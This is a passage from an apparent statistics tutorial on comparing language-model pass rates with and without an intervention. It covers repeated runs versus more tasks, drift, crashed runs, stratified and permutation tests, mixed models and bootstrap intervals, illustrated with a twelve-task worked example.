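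$$Q = \frac{(J-1)\left(J\sum_j C_j^2 - N^2\right)}{JN - \sum_i R_i^2}.$$

In run 1, the model passed five tasks at baseline and eight with the tool. Suppose that with the new system prompt it passed only tasks 9 to 12. Then *N* is 17, the sum of the squared $R_i$ is 41, and

$$Q = \frac{2\,(3 \times 105 - 17^2)}{3 \times 17 - 41} = 5.2.$$

A chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom gives p = 0.07. This approximation is poor here because the conditions disagree on only five tasks. Each of those tasks has exactly one pass, which under the null hypothesis is equally likely to belong to any of the three conditions. Of the 243 possible arrangements, 33 are at least as uneven as the observed one, so the exact p-value is 0.14. Tate and Brown compared the chi-square and *F* approximations with exact probabilities in three datasets and gave a rule of thumb for when chi-square is good enough.

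Cochran's *Q* doesn't assume normality, but it can use only one outcome per task and condition, so an evaluator with five runs would lose much of the data. Sphericity is a problem for *Q* too. Its chi-square distribution assumes that the conditions are interchangeable on every task, so it can also produce too many false positives if two conditions are nearly identical and the third improves performance on some tasks and reduces it equally on others.

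*Friedman's test* can be used on pass rates. It ranks the conditions within each task, gives tied conditions the average of their ranks, and compares the rank totals. This makes it insensitive to extreme values and to the shape of the distribution, but it also ignores the size of each change. The tool ranks first on both task 4, where it raised the number of passes from zero to five, and task 9, where it raised the number from four to five.

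With two conditions, Friedman's test reduces to counting improvements and declines. The worked example has five improvements and two declines, which gives an exact p-value of 0.45, compared with 0.10 from ANOVA. The rank test doesn't account for the improvements being mostly large and the declines small. Neither substitute estimates how much the tool helps, so the evaluator still has to report the difference in pass rates.

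### Practice, drift and shared memory

Unlike people, a model that starts each run afresh can't get tired or improve with practice. But an agent can leave files or save notes to a memory that later runs can read, and its second attempt at a task may succeed because of the first. The evaluator should restore the same clean environment before every run. If the intervention is itself a memory that grows over time, the independent unit is a whole sequence of runs, so the evaluator has to repeat the whole sequence.

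Some evaluation software caches each answer and returns it when the same prompt comes up again. Five runs would then be one run copied five times, and the run variance would appear to be zero. The evaluator has to turn this cache off. A cache that only saves the processing of a prompt's opening text is mostly harmless, because the model still generates a new answer.

Drift, meaning unannounced changes to a hosted model, is harder to rule out. If an update raised every task's pass rate by 10 points, and the evaluator ran the whole baseline before the update and all the tool runs after it, the tool's apparent gain would be 30 points instead of 20. No test could reveal the error, because the update would shift every task's difference by the same amount. The shift would also make the p-value smaller.

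*Interleaving* the runs protects against this. In the worked example, the evaluator could run the tasks in five rounds, each with one baseline run and one tool run of every task, close together in time and in random order. An update after the third round would then affect two of the five runs in each condition. If it raised both pass rates equally, it would cancel out of the difference. Recording the time and model version of every run lets the evaluator check whether baseline results changed between rounds.

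Interleaving can't correct for a change that affects only one condition, such as an update that makes the model better at using tools. In that case, the evaluator should report the results before and after the update separately.

### Crashed and timed-out runs

Some runs end without a gradable answer, and how the evaluator treats them can change the result. The evaluator can repeat a run if the cause is unrelated to the model or the intervention, such as a power cut or a provider outage. The same rule has to apply to both conditions, and the decision should depend only on the error log. Investigating crashes only when the model does badly with the intervention will bias the comparison in the intervention's favor.

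A run that crashes or times out because of something the model did should normally count as a fail. Suppose 10 of the 23 failed tool runs in the worked example timed out because the model kept running slow programs. Dropping them would raise the tool's overall pass rate from 37 of 60 (62%) to 37 of 50 (74%), and the gain over the baseline from 20 points to 32, even though a user would still have experienced the timeouts.

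When the cause is unclear, the evaluator can calculate the result twice, once counting the doubtful runs as fails and once excluding them, and report both results if the conclusion changes.

If an evaluator can't replace a missing run, they can compute the pass rate from the remaining four. That rate will be slightly less precise than the others, which hardly affects a test on the 12 differences. Losing all the runs of a task under one condition is worse, because the classical ANOVA then drops the task from every condition. In the Hebrew data, two of the eight groups of test items had no results for some combinations of conditions, so the ANOVA left out both groups, while the logistic models used them.

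ANOVA software can drop far more data than the analyst expects. Singmann warns that every participant in the word-color data had some missing responses. Unless the analyst removed these responses or told the ANOVA function to ignore them, the function would have excluded all 253 people and stopped with an error. The analyst might not notice a smaller loss. Long runs are more likely to crash, and hard tasks often need long runs, so the dropped tasks may be the ones on which a tool matters most.

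## Are more tasks or more runs needed?

The worked example used 60 runs per condition, but the p-value for a claim about new tasks was still 0.10. An evaluator who can do more runs could repeat the same 12 tasks or add new ones. Both reduce the standard error, but repeating tasks reduces only the part that comes from chance variation between runs.

### Where the standard error comes from

For task *i*, let $\delta_i$ be the tool's true effect, which is the model's probability of passing with the tool minus its probability at baseline. The observed difference $d_i$ is $\delta_i$ plus chance variation. The *law of total variance* splits the variance of a measurement into the variance of the true values between groups and the average variance within a group. With each task as a group,

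$$\operatorname{Var}(d_i) = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

The *task variance* $\omega^2$ is the variance of $\delta_i$ between tasks. It would be zero if the tool raised every task's probability by the same amount. The *run variance* $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single baseline run plus that of a single run with the tool, averaged over the tasks. Averaging *K* runs divides it by *K*. The estimated effect is the mean of *n* differences, so its squared standard error is

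$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma^2/K}{n}.$$

Adding tasks shrinks both parts, while adding runs per task shrinks only the second. Miller presented this formula for language model evaluations in 2024, when arguing for paired standard errors and repeated runs. Wang later measured the two parts on real benchmarks.

To estimate the run variance, the evaluator first estimates the variance of one run for each task in each condition. If the model passes *s* of *K* runs, the unbiased estimate is *s*(*K* − *s*)/[*K*(*K* − 1)]. Task 7 at baseline has two passes in five runs, which gives 2 × 3/20 = 0.30. The average over the 12 tasks is 0.117 at baseline and 0.100 with the tool, so the run variance is their sum, 0.217.

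The 12 differences in pass rate have a variance of 0.153. This includes run variance of 0.217/5 = 0.043 that remains after averaging over five runs, and subtracting it leaves a task variance of 0.109. Skipping the subtraction would overstate the task variance by 40%. The error can be much larger when the task variance is small. In Wang's test with five runs per question on a mathematics benchmark, the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions, because adding questions doesn't remove a bias that affects every question.

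Wang also warns against estimating run variance from the scatter of total scores across complete runs of a benchmark. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, that estimate had about 500 times the variance of the one based on per-question results.

Twelve tasks give only a rough estimate of the task variance. If the differences were normally distributed, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.40. The calculations below treat the estimate of 0.109 as exact, so they illustrate the trade-off better than they predict the result of a larger study.

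### Sixty runs, spent in different ways

The formula gives the standard error for any combination of tasks and runs, provided that any new tasks resemble the first 12:

| Tasks | Runs per task and condition | Total runs per condition | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 16.5 |
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 11.3 |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 10.5 |
| 12 | unlimited | unlimited | 9.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 9.5 |
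| 24 | 5 | 120 | 8.0 |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 8.5 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 7.4 |

Doubling the runs on the original tasks would lower the standard error from 11.3 to 10.5 points. Spending the same money on 12 more tasks would lower it to 8.0. Sixty runs spread across 20 tasks are as informative as unlimited runs on 12 tasks.

Even with unlimited runs per task, the result in the worked example probably wouldn't be significant at the 5% level. If the estimated effect stayed at 20 points, the *t* statistic would rise no higher than 20/9.5 = 2.09 (p ≈ 0.06), below the 2.20 needed with 12 tasks.

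For a fixed total of *M* = *nK* runs per condition, the formula becomes

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{K\omega^2 + \sigma^2}{M},$$

which is smallest when *K* is 1. If new tasks cost nothing and the claim is about tasks in general, the best design is therefore one run per condition on as many tasks as possible. This is the design McNemar's test was made for. It also makes the statistics less fragile, since Bowyer and colleagues argue that standard errors based on the normal approximation are inadequate for small benchmarks.

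Miller's formula for the number of tasks has the same two parts. For 80% power at the 0.05 level, it is

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(\omega^2 + \sigma^2/K)}{\delta^2},$$

where δ is the average effect to detect. For a 20-point effect and the variances in the worked example, it gives these requirements:

| Runs per task and condition | Tasks needed | Total runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
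| 2 | 43 | 86 |
| 5 | 30 | 150 |
| 10 | 26 | 260 |
| unlimited | 22 | unlimited |

The McNemar formula gave 62 tasks with one run per task. The small discrepancy arises because the variance of the 12 differences is calculated by dividing by 11 instead of 12. Using five runs per task cuts the number of tasks needed by more than half but more than doubles the total number of runs.

In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. He uses a task variance of 1/9, which seems to be a slip, because two models whose question scores each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5 have a task variance of 1/12. With 1/12, the detectable effect falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, so repetition is slightly more useful than he reports.

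### How large are the two parts in practice?

Whether to repeat runs depends on the ratio of run variance to task variance, which is about 2 in the worked example. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models, including pairs from the same training run, and found that run variance is usually larger than task variance in a paired comparison. Models with similar overall accuracy tend to do badly on the same questions, so subtracting their scores leaves little task variance.

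For two typical models on the 164 problems of HumanEval, Wang gives these approximate figures:

| Analysis | Standard error (points) | Difference needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

Pairing and averaging help about equally on their own, and together they make it possible to detect differences about a quarter as large.

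The gain is bigger for closely related models. Wang compares two versions of a model that were trained from the same starting point and tested repeatedly during training on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. A paired analysis with one run per task gave a *z* of 1.7 (p = 0.09), and averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised it to 3.5 (p = 0.0005). The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from the runs, so the run variance was about 36 times the task variance. With that ratio, the formula predicts that five runs would multiply *z* by 2.1, which fits the result well. The five saved versions aren't quite repeated runs of one model, though, because the model kept changing between them.

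Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They reanalyze the results of their earlier study of 16 models, with five runs on each of 99 programming problems. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that gained most. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so there was little run variance to remove.

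The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues studied the score of one model, while Wang studied differences between two models. A single score includes all the variation in difficulty between tasks, but pairing removes much of it from a difference. In the worked example, unlimited runs would narrow the interval for the baseline pass rate by 26% compared with one run, and the interval for the difference between baseline and tool by 42%. Advice about how often to repeat a benchmark for a leaderboard therefore doesn't apply to testing an intervention.

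Neither study measured the task variance of interventions directly, but Zhou and colleagues ran every model with two prompts and report that their paired comparison could detect differences of about 5 points. Given a run variance of about 0.10 over the two prompts, that figure implies a task variance of only about 0.01, though the calculation is rough because it uses rounded numbers. This suggests that the variance from rewording a prompt may be mostly run variance, as it was for Wang's closely related models. A tool that makes a few impossible tasks easy, as in the worked example, will have a larger task variance.

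Repeating tasks loses less precision when run variance is much larger than task variance. If it is 36 times as large, spending a fixed number of runs on a fifth as many tasks, with five runs each, increases the standard error by only about 5%, compared with 53% in the worked example.

An evaluator with no pilot data can start from Wang's rule of thumb for one run per task, which estimates the variance of the paired difference as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's accuracy. The variance was close to this value on most of the benchmarks he studied. For the baseline accuracy of 41.7%, the rule gives 0.24, compared with 0.33 in the worked example. The rule is for models of similar ability, so it can underestimate the variance when an intervention has very uneven effects.

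### When tasks are scarce or expensive

The rule of one run per task assumes that new tasks are free. A good coding task needs a clear description, a working environment and reliable tests, which may cost far more than running a model on it. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs for a single score when tasks and runs have different costs. The same derivation for a paired comparison gives

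$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\omega^2}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of one task}}{\text{cost of one pair of runs}}},$$

where a pair is one run under each condition. Suppose an expert charges $100 to write and check a task, and a pair of runs costs $2. With the variances in the worked example, the best number is $\sqrt{1.98 \times 50}$, or about 10 runs per condition.

At those prices, any number of runs per task from 5 to 20 gives a standard error within 4% of the lowest possible for the same budget. A single run per task gives one 45% above the lowest. A second run becomes worthwhile once a new task costs slightly more than one pair of runs.

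Sometimes no more tasks exist. A mathematics competition may have only 30 problems, and a rare kind of software failure may have only a dozen usable cases. Repeating the runs is then the only way to reduce the noise, and Miller advises stopping when $\sigma^2/K$ is much smaller than $\omega^2$. In the worked example, $\sigma^2/K$ is 0.043 after five runs and $\omega^2$ is 0.109, so more runs would still help a little.

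Changing the wording of the prompt between runs may be more useful than repeating it exactly. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of dividing the same number of model calls on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that first added questions and then added different wordings. A design with a single prompt and no repetition stopped improving once it had used every question, while the design that varied the wording eventually reached about half that error.

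Messing estimated a single accuracy, which ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. To compare two conditions, the evaluator could write five versions of each task and run each version once with the tool and once without. The two runs of each version form a pair because they share the same wording. The five pairs still belong to one task, so the evaluator should average them before testing.

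### Repeating in order to measure the noise

A test of whether an effect holds on new tasks doesn't need repeated runs, because the spread of the single-run differences already includes both the variance between tasks and the variance between runs of the same task. But with one run per task, the evaluator can't separate the two, and so can't tell whether to spend the next budget on more tasks or more runs. Repeated runs are also essential for measuring reliability, for example when an agent has to succeed every time.

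Repeating only some of the tasks is often enough. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider an evaluator who wants five runs of each of 880 coding tasks but can carry out only 1,100 of those 4,400 runs. Their method runs every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the second run nearly always agrees with the first, the missing runs would probably agree too, so the method can report a narrower interval. On recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the method was compared with choosing 1,100 runs at random. Its intervals were narrower on average for 15 of 16 model setups, with a median reduction of 31%.

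These intervals are for the average of the 4,400 planned runs of one model. They don't apply to new tasks or to a difference between conditions, but the design is easy to reuse. With 60 runs per condition, the evaluator in the worked example could run 48 tasks and then run 12 of them a second time. The repeats would allow an estimate of the run variance, and the standard error would be only slightly larger, at 7.9 points instead of the 7.4 from 60 tasks. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task before deciding whether to repeat more.

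Averaging many runs can also make a trivial effect significant. In one of Wang's examples, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, one with a 60% chance of getting each question right and the other with a 61% chance. With enough runs, the difference becomes significant, yet both models would approach 100% accuracy if each answered repeatedly and took a majority vote. The evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter in practice.

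### Why lowering the temperature doesn't help

Setting the temperature to zero can remove most of the variance between runs without repeating them. Miller advises against it unless people will use the model at that temperature, because this may shift the variance from runs to tasks.

Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance between runs of the same question is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it's always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. The variance between runs is now zero, but the variance between questions has tripled to 1/4. A score from one run per question is as noisy as before, and averaging more runs no longer helps.

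Setting the temperature to zero can also bias the score. If the model's probabilities of answering each task correctly are spread evenly from one third to 1, its average accuracy is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero.

Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what short programs do, fit this argument. Run variance was the larger part of the total variance in the paired comparisons at a temperature of 0.8, while task variance was the larger part at 0.2. The total variance was about the same at both temperatures.

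For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without writing out its reasoning, Miller recommends using the probability the model gives to the correct answer as the score. This removes the run variance, as unlimited runs would, without changing the model's behavior. It doesn't work for agents or for models that reason before they answer.

### These 12 tasks or tasks like them?

If the claim is only about the 12 tasks in the worked example, their selection is no longer a source of chance. The task variance drops out of the formula, leaving

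$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{nK} = \frac{0.217}{60},$$

or a standard error of 6.0 points. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the tool's average effect on these tasks is 8 to 32 points. For new tasks, it was −5 to 45. More runs can make the first interval as narrow as the evaluator likes.

The *Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test*, a stratified test that avoids matching runs arbitrarily, suits this narrower claim. Each task is a *stratum*, with its own table of passes and failures under the two conditions. On task 4, the model passed all 5 runs with the tool and none of the 5 without it. If the tool made no difference, the five passes would be a random selection from the 10 runs, so an average of 2.5 would be with the tool.

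For a task with $m_i$ passes in 10 runs, the expected number with the tool is $m_i/2$ and the variance is $m_i(10 - m_i)/36$. For task 4, the variance is 25/36, or 0.69. Tasks 1, 2, 11 and 12 have a variance of zero because all their runs had the same outcome. The test adds up the passes with the tool, the expected numbers and the variances over all tasks:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(37 - 31)^2}{4.39} = 8.20, \qquad p = 0.004.$$

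Some software applies a continuity correction, which gives a statistic of 6.89 and a p-value of 0.009. With one run per condition, every stratum is a single pair and the uncorrected statistic equals McNemar's. McNemar's test is therefore a special case of this test, which can also use all five runs without arbitrarily pairing them.

Both p-values are correct, because the 0.004 applies to these 12 tasks and the earlier 0.10 applies to new tasks.

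Zhou and colleagues report two intervals for GPT-4.1's score on their 99 problems. The interval was 4.1 points wide for a claim about only those problems and 18.2 points wide for a claim about new problems. Treating all 495 runs as independent gave a width of 8.6 points, which is wrong for either claim.

### Clark's argument about words

Psychologists who study language had the same dispute, and in 1973 Herbert Clark named the mistake the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. The levels of a *fixed effect* are the only ones of interest, while the levels of a *random effect* are a sample from a larger population. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman.

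Suppose people type nouns and verbs equally fast on average. One researcher picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them and finds that they type the nouns significantly faster. Another researcher picks different words and finds that people type the verbs significantly faster. Both differences are real and would replicate with new participants typing the same words, because the nouns and verbs in each sample happen to differ in typing speed. But neither result supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

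In an evaluation, tasks correspond to words and runs to people. In Clark's example, the nouns and verbs were also different items, so any difference in their difficulty would distort the comparison. Running the same tasks in both conditions removes that problem, but the tool may still happen to suit the chosen tasks better than others.

More runs make the fallacy worse. If the tool had no average effect on tasks in general, but its effect varied between tasks as in the worked example, the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test would have about the same problem as the pooled McNemar test. With 12 tasks, it would be significant in more than a fifth of studies with five runs per condition, and in about three quarters of studies with 100. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated psychology experiments and found that tests accounting for variation among people or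 among words, but not both, could in extreme cases have at least ten times the intended false positive rate.

Ball and colleagues argue that evaluations of language models easily make this mistake. They asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of mangoes and peaches, using 500 random lists for each version of the test. With 20 items per list, it was right 48% of the time. Putting the list before the question raised accuracy to 76%, and replacing the two fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it to 30%. The usual margin of error with 500 lists was about 4 points, but it accounted only for the choice of lists, not for the choice of words and phrasing. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones may count far better, but the statistical point still applies.

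*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) raises the same objection to GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems with altered details. The paper describes mixed models as the usual remedy, because they can include random effects for individual items.

A reasonable objection is that the tasks in a benchmark are rarely a true random sample. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent public problems on a programming website, which they describe as a census of one period instead of a random draw, so they call the wider interval, which assumes random sampling of tasks, an idealization. Cheng and colleagues avoid the issue by defining the target as the planned tasks and runs. Their guarantee then depends only on choosing the runs to carry out at random, which the evaluator controls.

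The wider interval seems the better default, even when the population of tasks is vague, because it at least accounts for how the result would have differed on other tasks. The narrower target is easier to defend mathematically.

Like the tasks, the intervention can be a sample from a larger set. Testing one carefully written system prompt on 500 tasks can show whether that prompt helps. Showing that careful prompts help in general would require several prompts, preferably by different writers, with the prompt treated as another random effect. More runs or more tasks with the same prompt can't show how much the result depends on its wording.

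## When is another method better than both tests?

Repeated-measures ANOVA and the clustered versions of McNemar's test reduce each task to one difference in pass rate. That works well with two conditions and the same number of runs for every task, but many evaluations are harder to analyze. An evaluator may run some tasks ten times and others twice, change both the tool and the prompt in one experiment, or have too few tasks to trust a normal approximation.

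### A logistic model with a separate effect for each task

A *logistic mixed model* is a logistic regression with random effects for the tasks. Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the probability of passing task *i* under condition *j*, and let $x_j$ be 0 at baseline and 1 with the tool. Then

$$\log\frac{\pi_{ij}}{1-\pi_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_j + u_i + v_i x_j.$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the log-odds for a typical task at baseline and $\beta_1$ is the tool's effect on a typical task. $u_i$ is how much easier task *i* is than a typical task, and $v_i$ is how much more the tool helps with task *i* than with a typical task. The software treats $u_i$ and $v_i$ as random draws from normal distributions and estimates their variances. In the R package lme4, the formula is `cbind(passes, fails) ~ condition + (1 + condition | task)`.

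The analyst can test the tool's effect with a *likelihood ratio test*, fitting the equation with and without $\beta_1$ and comparing how probable each version makes the data. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) proposed using this test with a linear model to compare a baseline and a new language system on the same test sentences.

The last term, $v_i x_j$, corresponds to the condition-by-task variation in ANOVA. Leaving it out means assuming that the tool multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor on every task. All 120 runs in the worked example would then be evidence about that one factor, and with enough runs its standard error would shrink almost to zero, even with only 12 tasks. With the term included, the standard error of $\beta_1$ can't fall much below the standard deviation of $v_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$, however many runs there are.

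Published analyses often leave this term out. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fits logistic mixed models to repeated runs with two factors, modality and search, but the only random effect is an intercept for each prompt. Kuhn and Couch (2025) made the same choice in *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, which compares three language models on 25 programming questions with three runs each. The intervals in both analyses are therefore probably too narrow for claims about new questions.

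Tasks can have different numbers of runs, because the equation applies to each run separately. A task with ten runs gets more weight than a task with two, but less than five times as much if the tool's effect varies between tasks. With the variances from the worked example, the simpler linear version of the model would give the ten-run task about 1.7 times the weight of the two-run task.

The equation can also easily include several factors. If the evaluator tests the tool and a new prompt in all four combinations, the equation has terms for the tool, the prompt and their interaction, each with its own task-specific part.

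### Turning an odds ratio back into percentage points

The model's estimate of the tool's effect is an *odds ratio*, $e^{\beta_1}$, which few readers can picture, and the obvious way to convert it to a more familiar measure gives the wrong answer.

In the worked example, the overall odds of passing were 25 to 35 at baseline and 37 to 23 with the tool, an odds ratio of 2.25. The Mantel-Haenszel formula, which estimates a single odds ratio from comparisons within tasks, gives 3.6. Both are correct. They differ because pass rates can't change much on tasks that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails, so the overall pass rate changes less than the pass rate of a task with a middling pass rate. Applying the within-task ratio of 3.6 to the overall baseline pass rate of 41.7% would give 72%, a gain of 30 points, when the observed gain was 20.

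To get the difference in percentage points, the analyst should predict each task's probability of passing under each condition, average the predictions over the tasks, and subtract one average from the other. For a claim about new tasks, the analyst averages over the estimated distributions of $u_i$ and $v_i$. The difference depends heavily on how the tasks' pass probabilities are distributed. An odds ratio of 3.6 raises the average pass rate by 28 percentage points if every task starts at 50%, but by only 7 if half the tasks start at 5% and half at 95%.

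Kuhn and Couch estimated that the odds of a better score were 1.73 times as high for Claude 4 Sonnet as for GPT-4.1, with an interval from 0.92 to 3.26. They label this a 95% interval in their slides, but it matches their p-value of 0.156 only if it is a 90% interval. The 95% interval would run from about 0.81 to 3.7.

### Why the fit can fail with few tasks

Task 4 went from no passes to five, so its best-fitting odds ratio is infinite. Wherever all five runs of a task gave the same result, the log-odds estimated from those runs alone is also plus or minus infinity. Only the assumption that task effects follow a normal distribution keeps the estimates finite. The software also has to estimate two variances, and usually a correlation, from just 12 tasks.

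The software sometimes reports that the fit did not converge. It may also return a variance of exactly zero or a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, which R calls a *singular fit*. A zero variance for $v_i$ is the dangerous case because it removes the last term from the equation, and the p-value is then calculated as if the runs were independent evidence about new tasks. Arawjo gives datasets too small for such models as one reason AI evaluation needs its own statistical software.

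Analysts can decide in advance what to do if a fit fails. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), for example, reports a simpler model without the interaction if the full model doesn't converge. Dropping an interaction between two factors is reasonable, but if the claim is about new tasks, it isn't reasonable to drop $v_i$ just to get rid of a convergence warning. A paired t-test on the 12 differences is a better fallback.

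### What NIST found

In February 2026, NIST compared logistic mixed models with simpler methods, using simulations and the results of 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes how three kinds of interval performed on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

| Method | Benchmark accuracy (these questions) | Generalized accuracy (similar questions) |
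|---|---|---|
| Simple average, with the spread between questions as the error | Too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Average that uses the repeated runs of each question | Valid and much narrower | Valid and narrower |
| Logistic mixed model | Not shown | Narrowest, but needs more assumptions |

The simple average gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy because it counts differences in difficulty between questions as chance.

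The mixed model has an advantage only if it is well specified. NIST notes that analysts can check some of its assumptions, and that these checks can reveal problems with a benchmark. The mixed model can also separate variation between questions from variation between runs. A set of language models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and a test of formal logic, but they answered a given question more consistently on the table problems. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models.

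All of these intervals are for the accuracy of one language model, not for the difference an intervention makes. Part of the extra precision presumably comes from analyzing 22 models together, which gives a good estimate of each question's difficulty. An evaluator with one model and two conditions has much less information about difficulty, and pairing already removes most of its effect. A mixed model therefore seems less useful for a simple paired comparison than in NIST's setting.

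### Flipping the signs

The *sign-flip permutation test*, which Kübler and colleagues use for repeated runs, doesn't assume any particular distribution of pass rates. It assumes that a task's five baseline runs and five tool runs are interchangeable if the tool changes nothing. Swapping the two sets reverses the sign of the task's difference in pass rate.

The p-value of 0.17 in the worked example is 22/128, because 22 of the 128 possible combinations of signs give a total at least as far from zero as the observed 12. Seven tasks changed, by 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, −1 and −1 passes. If all seven changes were positive, the total would be 16, and making a change of size *s* negative lowers the total by 2*s*. The total is therefore 12 or more only if the sizes of the negative changes add up to 2 or less. There is one way to have no negative changes, four ways to have one of the one-pass changes negative,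 and six ways to have two. These 11 combinations and their mirror images, which total −12 or less, make 22.

The F-test gave 0.10. Much of the gap between 0.10 and 0.17 comes from ties, because 12 of the 22 combinations give a total of exactly 12 or −12. Counting only half of those, as the mid-p version of McNemar's test does, gives 16/128, or 0.125. The F-test also assumes a smooth normal curve, which only roughly fits seven changes of such different sizes. With so few changed tasks, 0.17 is the safer figure to report.

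The test is exact if the tool changes no task's chance of passing and the tasks are independent. For the weaker null hypothesis that gains on some tasks balance losses on others, the distribution of the differences must also be symmetric around zero. Both conditions should also have the same number of runs. With five runs in one and ten in the other, the two pass rates aren't interchangeable even if the tool has no effect, because the rate from five runs varies more.

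The evaluator's choice of what to shuffle determines which tasks the result applies to. Shuffling the ten single runs within each task, instead of swapping whole sets of five, gives a p-value of roughly 0.01, close to the corrected Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel result. Both results apply only to these 12 tasks.

With one run per task, every change is 1 or −1, so flipping each sign at random is equivalent to flipping a coin, and the test becomes McNemar's exact test. In Arawjo's simulations, the two had identical false positive rates and power. Chandrahas's package evalci tries every combination of signs for up to 12 tasks. For larger sets, it draws combinations at random, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/(number of draws + 1).

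### Resampling the tasks

The *bootstrap* gives a confidence interval instead of a p-value. For the worked example, the evaluator draws 12 tasks at random from the original 12, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator includes all ten runs of a task each time it is drawn, then computes the average gain. After repeating the draw and the calculation thousands of times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

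That interval runs from about 0 to 42 points, compared with −5 to 45 from the t-test. It is narrower partly because the bootstrap divides by 12 instead of 11 when estimating the spread, which gives a standard error of 10.8 points instead of 11.3. The bootstrap also doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate.

Resampling whole tasks already covers the chance variation between runs, since each task's difference includes it. Resampling the runs within each task as well would count this variation twice and raise the standard error to 12.1 points.

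The bootstrap resamples only the tasks in the sample, so its intervals are unreliable when there are few tasks. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested this on sets of 100 mathematics problems made from templates. Variants of one template are related in the same way as runs of one task. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20, and 85% with 10. For coding tasks, they contained it 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories and 0% when they came from one.

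Qiu estimates the variation between templates from pilot data on other questions and widens the ordinary interval to match. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. The results are for the score of one language model, but an evaluator who had already tested similar tools on other tasks could use those tests to estimate the variance between tasks in the same way.

### How the methods do on small samples

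Arawjo compared many more methods for his package evalstats. His synthetic pass/fail data had pass rates from 2% to 98%, and correlations between the two conditions from almost none to 0.95. Some scenarios were deliberately lopsided, with nearly all the disagreements favoring one side. He also used scores on continuous scales and on scales from 1 to 5. For a check on real data, he drew small samples from large sets of benchmark results and treated the result on the full set as the truth. These are the shares of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true paired difference:

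| Interval and data | 15 items | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, synthetic pass/fail | 62.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 88.6% |
| Bootstrap, real pass/fail | 83.0% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Bonett–Price, synthetic pass/fail | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Bootstrap, synthetic continuous | 91.7% | 93.5% | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| Paired t, synthetic continuous | 94.9% | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.0% |

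The synthetic pass/fail scenarios are harder on the bootstrap than most real evaluations, since on real results it was adequate by about 80 items. With 15 or 30 items, its intervals were too narrow on both synthetic and real results.

The main cause is a shortage of discordant pairs. If 10% of tasks are discordant, a sample of 15 tasks has a 21% chance of containing none, and the bootstrap interval, like the Wald interval, then has zero width. A sample of 500 would contain about 50 discordant tasks. This explains why the bootstrap had as much power as mid-p and a false positive rate close to 5% in Kotawala's simulations with 500 tasks, so the two studies don't conflict.

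Pass rates from several runs are closer to the continuous scores than to single passes and fails. The paired t interval did very well on the continuous scores, even with 15 items, which supports using the ANOVA. Arawjo still recommends the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* for p-values on numeric scores, because it doesn't assume normality and is slightly more conservative in small samples. The test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. In his simulations of continuous scores, the Wilcoxon and t-tests both had false positive rates of about 5% and power of about 54%.

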